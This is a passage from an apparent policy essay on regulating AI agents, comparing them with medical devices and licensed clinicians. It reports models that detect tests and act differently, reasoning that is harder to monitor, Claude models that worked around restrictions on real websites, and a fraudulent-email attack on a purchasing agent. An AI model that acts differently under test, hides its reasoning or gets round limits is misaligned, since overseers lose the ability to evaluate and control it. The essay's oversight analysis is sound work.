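- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

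A ward running out of saline would probably fit none of these reporting categories. Hospitals would need a second reporting route for ordinary harm and for near misses, such as orders that the purchasing system had to block. Reports on agents could be more informative than those on infusion pumps, because the agent's log would record how many orders it had placed. Forty blocked orders would be more concerning out of 400 than out of 400,000.

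The developer may change the model, the vendor may change the model's instructions, and the hospital may change the database the model reads. After any of these changes, performance on the first 600 orders might not predict performance on the next 600. A change plan like those for medical AI could require the new version to repeat several thousand past orders and do at least as well as the old one, then have a clerk approve its orders for a week. The hospital would also need to be able to return to the old version, which depends on the developer keeping it available.

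In a safety case, the vendor might claim that the agent will not leave a ward without an essential item, and cite the spending limits, the fallback formula and the trial results as support. A reviewer could ask what happens if someone emails the agent a fraudulent notice that the hospital has changed suppliers. If the vendor has no evidence about that, the hospital should treat the gap as a reason to withhold permission, as EASA did with one-pilot cruise.

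A patient harmed by a shortage might sue the hospital, which might blame the vendor, which might blame the developer. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That rule would clearly matter if the agent broke into a supplier's computer to find a lower price. It is less obvious who would pay if the agent misjudged how much saline to buy. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a separate House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

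Congress also has to decide whether approval should protect a developer from lawsuits, as premarket approval protects device makers under *Riegel*. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), while the three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Guidant's record is a reason to keep lawsuits available, because a regulator may not learn of a fault the maker hides.

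### Licensing AI like a clinician

A medical board checks that a doctor has passed examinations and practised under supervision, then licenses the doctor to work across a whole field rather than for a list of intended uses. It also investigates complaints. Eric Bressman, commenting on Utah's pilots, and Hunt and colleagues, in their study of eye screening, both suggested licensing AI in a similar way.

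This approach suits work that depends on judgment. A board could ask whether a competent professional would have made the same decision, even in a case that no test had covered. It could also license an AI one field at a time, so a model licensed to renew blood pressure tablets would need separate permission for antidepressants.

Examinations are less informative about an AI than about a person, though. A doctor who passes a hard pharmacology exam can almost certainly also read a label and notice that a patient is distressed. A language model may pass the same exam and fail at something much easier, so examiners would have to test it for abilities they can take for granted in human candidates.

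Licensing also relies on the holder staying recognisably the same, as doctors largely do because they change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight. Doctors are careful partly because losing their licence would end their career. Suspending a model's licence can influence only the company behind it, so the board would in practice be regulating a manufacturer.

The greatest difference is in how errors spread. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have one doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous blind spot. About ten clinics will be affected, and very probably fewer than 30. If all the clinics instead use one model with the same 1 per cent chance of a blind spot, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will be affected and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will. The average is the same, but only the shared model could plausibly fail in every clinic at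 once. However, a developer who finds the flaw in a shared model can correct it everywhere at once, while retraining doctors takes years.

Field limits and supervised practice are therefore worth adopting, as Utah has already done. Calling the arrangement a "licence" adds little unless the board can also test each new version and hold a company responsible for it.

### Where the device analogy breaks

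Medical devices of the same model also share flaws. Every Sprint Fidelis lead had the same thin design, but the leads broke one at a time over several years, and each could harm only its own patient. Copies of a general AI model may order supplies, answer patients and write software on the same day. An email that deceives one copy will often deceive the others, so an attacker needs to find the weakness only once.

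Testing poses a deeper problem because some language models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A pacemaker behaves on a laboratory bench as it will in a patient because nothing in it responds to being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the company, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has demonstrated this effect in language models with OpenAI. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software detected an official emissions test and cut their emissions. But Volkswagen's engineers had programmed the cars to do so, whereas a model can acquire the tendency in training without anyone intending it.

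This undermines the 3/n rule, which assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 3,000 clean results may be very weak evidence of how it will behave in the hospital. The main limit on testing in aviation was the number of hours it would take, but more hours would not solve this problem.

Agents can also look for ways around a limit. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal, but the finding matters for oversight because an agent with a web browser usually has other ways to act when it reaches a limit, whereas a defibrillator has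 none once it has delivered its programmed treatments.

Supervisors could try to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and they can better control what it reveals when asked. The institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

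These results make a safety case for general AI harder to write. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer might make, including that a model is unable to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, and that it would not try. The inability argument was convincing for early chatbots but is much weaker for agents that can break into other companies' computers. Safeguards depend partly on monitoring, which is becoming harder. The argument that a model would not try has to rely on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

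The device tools still have some use. Tools that restrict what an agent can reach lose the least effectiveness, while tools that infer its future behaviour from its past behaviour lose the most. For example, a spending limit that the purchasing system enforces works whether or not the agent knows it is being tested.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Testing a finished model also comes too late for some risks. An unreleased AI model can act on the internet from inside the company developing it, whereas a defibrillator cannot shock a member of the public until a surgeon implants it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. It adds that the danger depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring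 covers every use of a model. Outside evaluators can check those procedures only by working inside the company.

In autumn 2026 two developers began to admit such outsiders. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, though Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

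The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. But the review was not merely a friendly endorsement, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on another point and thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

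Readers cannot fully check it, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers advance. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose where the missing evidence had mattered.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). Each organisation has a defined subject. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar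 behaviour.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the arrangements fell well short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

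Embedded assessors resemble the FDA inspectors who visit device factories, but they have much less power. An FDA inspector has a legal right to enter a factory and copy records, and the manufacturer does not choose the inspector or set the questions. The FDA also withholds trade secrets from its published summaries, so the secrecy around embedded assessments is less unusual than it looks. The more important difference is that the FDA can refuse or recall a device after seeing the confidential evidence, while METR can only publish its opinion.

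The SAFE AI Act would narrow that gap by putting government evaluators inside the companies and giving the Commerce Secretary power to act on their findings. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), also asks for mandatory and independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.
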